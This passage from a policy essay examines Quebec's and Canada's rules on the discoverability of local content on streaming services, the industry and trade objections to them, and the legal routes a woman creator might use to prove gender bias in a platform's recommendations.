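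None of this applied in August 2026, when Geist wrote that the government still had to create an oversight office and pass regulations. No later announcement seems to have changed that. During the autumn election campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed a 30% minimum for French-language content on large platforms (Plante, *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*, 2026). Once the law applies, companies could face penalties of up to C$15,000 a day (Cassels, *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio*, 2025).

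### The dispute over local work

Quebec's government argues that French-language culture will decline online if nobody intervenes. Culture minister Mathieu Lacombe said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes", quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). In a cabinet memorandum, the Gouvernement du Québec adds that Ottawa could repeal the Online Streaming Act, which would leave Quebec without protection unless it had its own law. Quebec's film and television producers welcomed the law as an "important step", according to Cartt's *Quebec legislature adopts law mandating French-language content discoverability on streaming platforms*.

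The Digital Media Association (DIMA), which represents music streaming services, replied to the CRTC that Canadians should decide what they discover. DIMA's *Let Canadians Choose* (2026) says Canadians are overwhelmingly satisfied with their ability to find Canadian music. This is weak evidence, because people don't notice the absence of songs they have never been shown. DIMA's complaint that the CRTC published its framework before finishing the audio review is more persuasive, since the two may have to be consistent.

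In its final submission to that review, DIMA (2025) also objected to extending older broadcasting rules to streaming. One difference between radio and streaming supports this objection. A radio station can play a local song to everyone, and a listener who dislikes it has little effect on the next broadcast, but skips on a streaming service train the recommender. If a quota puts songs in front of people who don't want them, their skips could lead the system to recommend those songs less.

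The Canadian cable companies Rogers and Cogeco told the CRTC that they preferred to rely largely on the market rather than on strict rules. The Directors Guild of Canada wanted platforms to report how their recommendations bring content to viewers. Such reports could show whether there is a problem to correct, which would be useful even to opponents of quotas.

Collins (2026), in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*, reports that a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised objections to Canada's discoverability rules, among other policies, with the negotiators. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the United States had pressed Canada to change its position on those rules. According to Geist, American officials denied that the French language was a concern.

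The exporters have a point, because reserving a place for a local song denies that place to foreign songs, whether the singer is American or Icelandic. A narrower rule could correct only the bias a service adds, by requiring the local share of its recommendations to match the local share of the music people choose for themselves.

Canada is also in a dispute with streaming companies over money. A 15% contribution to Canadian programming applies to video services, but the position of music services was unresolved in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and major music DSPs on alert as Canada triples streaming tax*. Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026) reports that in November the culture minister would not say when streaming companies would start to pay their share. Payments may increase the supply of Canadian work,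 but they don't change how a service ranks it.

Australians have made a similar complaint about exposure. *Spotify Wrapped is a stitch-up for Australian artists* (2026) blames algorithms for the scarcity of Australians in Wrapped, Spotify's annual summary of what each user played. The article appeared on 3 December 2026, as Wrapped came out, in The Point, an outlet of the Australia Institute think tank. It reports that Australian songwriters' share of streaming fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year, and explains the fall with Will Page's argument that recommenders take account of language but not geography.

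The fall is real, but neither that figure nor Wrapped separates songs people searched for from songs Spotify recommended. Page's argument fits poorly with Spotify's own guide, and The Point gives no source for its claim that most services build playlists with large language models. Malik and Morrow's comparison of playlists supports the complaint better, though not conclusively.

British musicians had raised the same worry a few years earlier. A parliamentary committee heard that algorithms based on worldwide play counts might favour American artists over British ones, and the government commissioned a review of the evidence. In *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) found very little public research on how commercial recommenders work or affect music markets. Most studies used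 simulations on limited data, or company data that nobody else could check. Gender was the most studied characteristic of artists and users. The review found some work on nationality, but no sustained analysis of ethnicity, class or disability.

The French study of a live service has since filled part of that gap, but Canada and Quebec have legislated without comparable published evidence from their own markets. Their case depends partly on a judgement that local culture deserves support. That judgement doesn't require proof that an algorithm is biased, although a claim that algorithms caused the decline would.

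### What a woman would have to prove

Rules on local work don't require equal exposure for women. The outcomes in the CRTC's framework mention French-language and Indigenous work, minority-language communities, and regional and cultural diversity, but not gender. A local quota could reduce women's exposure. For example, if women make 30% of the foreign songs a service recommends and 20% of the local ones, raising the local share from 10% to 30% lowers women's overall share from 29% to 27%.

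A creator who suspects bias would have to rely on discrimination law. Under EU law, she could claim direct discrimination if the platform ranked her work lower because she is a woman, for example by using her gender setting. She could claim indirect discrimination if a seemingly neutral rule, such as ranking by past popularity, put women at a particular disadvantage. She wouldn't have to prove intent, but the platform could defend the rule as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

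She would first need evidence that suggests discrimination. The platform would then have to prove that there was none. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to justify it once women showed that they earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. A court might apply similar reasoning to an opaque ranking, but this is untested.

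Some studies of creative platforms would help a woman challenging a platform's ranking more than others. Kim's finding that men on Behance have more followers shows a gap, but not that anything Behance did caused it. SongData's list of country songs would help her more because it records the output of one Spotify feature. Spotify could reply that sorting by popularity serves listeners. She could answer that a fairer order would serve them nearly as well and cite the re-ranking simulations, though these did not involve real listeners.

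The law also might not cover her claim. The EU directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services excludes media content, and a streaming service could argue that a playlist is media content. Another directive protects self-employed people, but it doesn't mention rankings. In Canada, she would have to show that the platform's service disadvantaged her and that her gender was a factor, and the platform could then try to justify its practice. A musician who loses exposure because of nationality would have a harder time in the EU, since the directive on racial equality covers ethnic origin but excludes differences in treatment based on nationality.

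No court or regulator seems to have decided a case in which a recommender gave someone's creative work less exposure because of gender. The nearest precedent is a February 2025 ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Meta's algorithm had discriminated by gender in choosing which Facebook users saw job adverts. Campaigners had supplied statistics on who saw the adverts, and Meta failed to show that its system didn't discriminate. The Institute's rulings aren't binding, and the people disadvantaged in this case were users who missed the adverts rather than creators.
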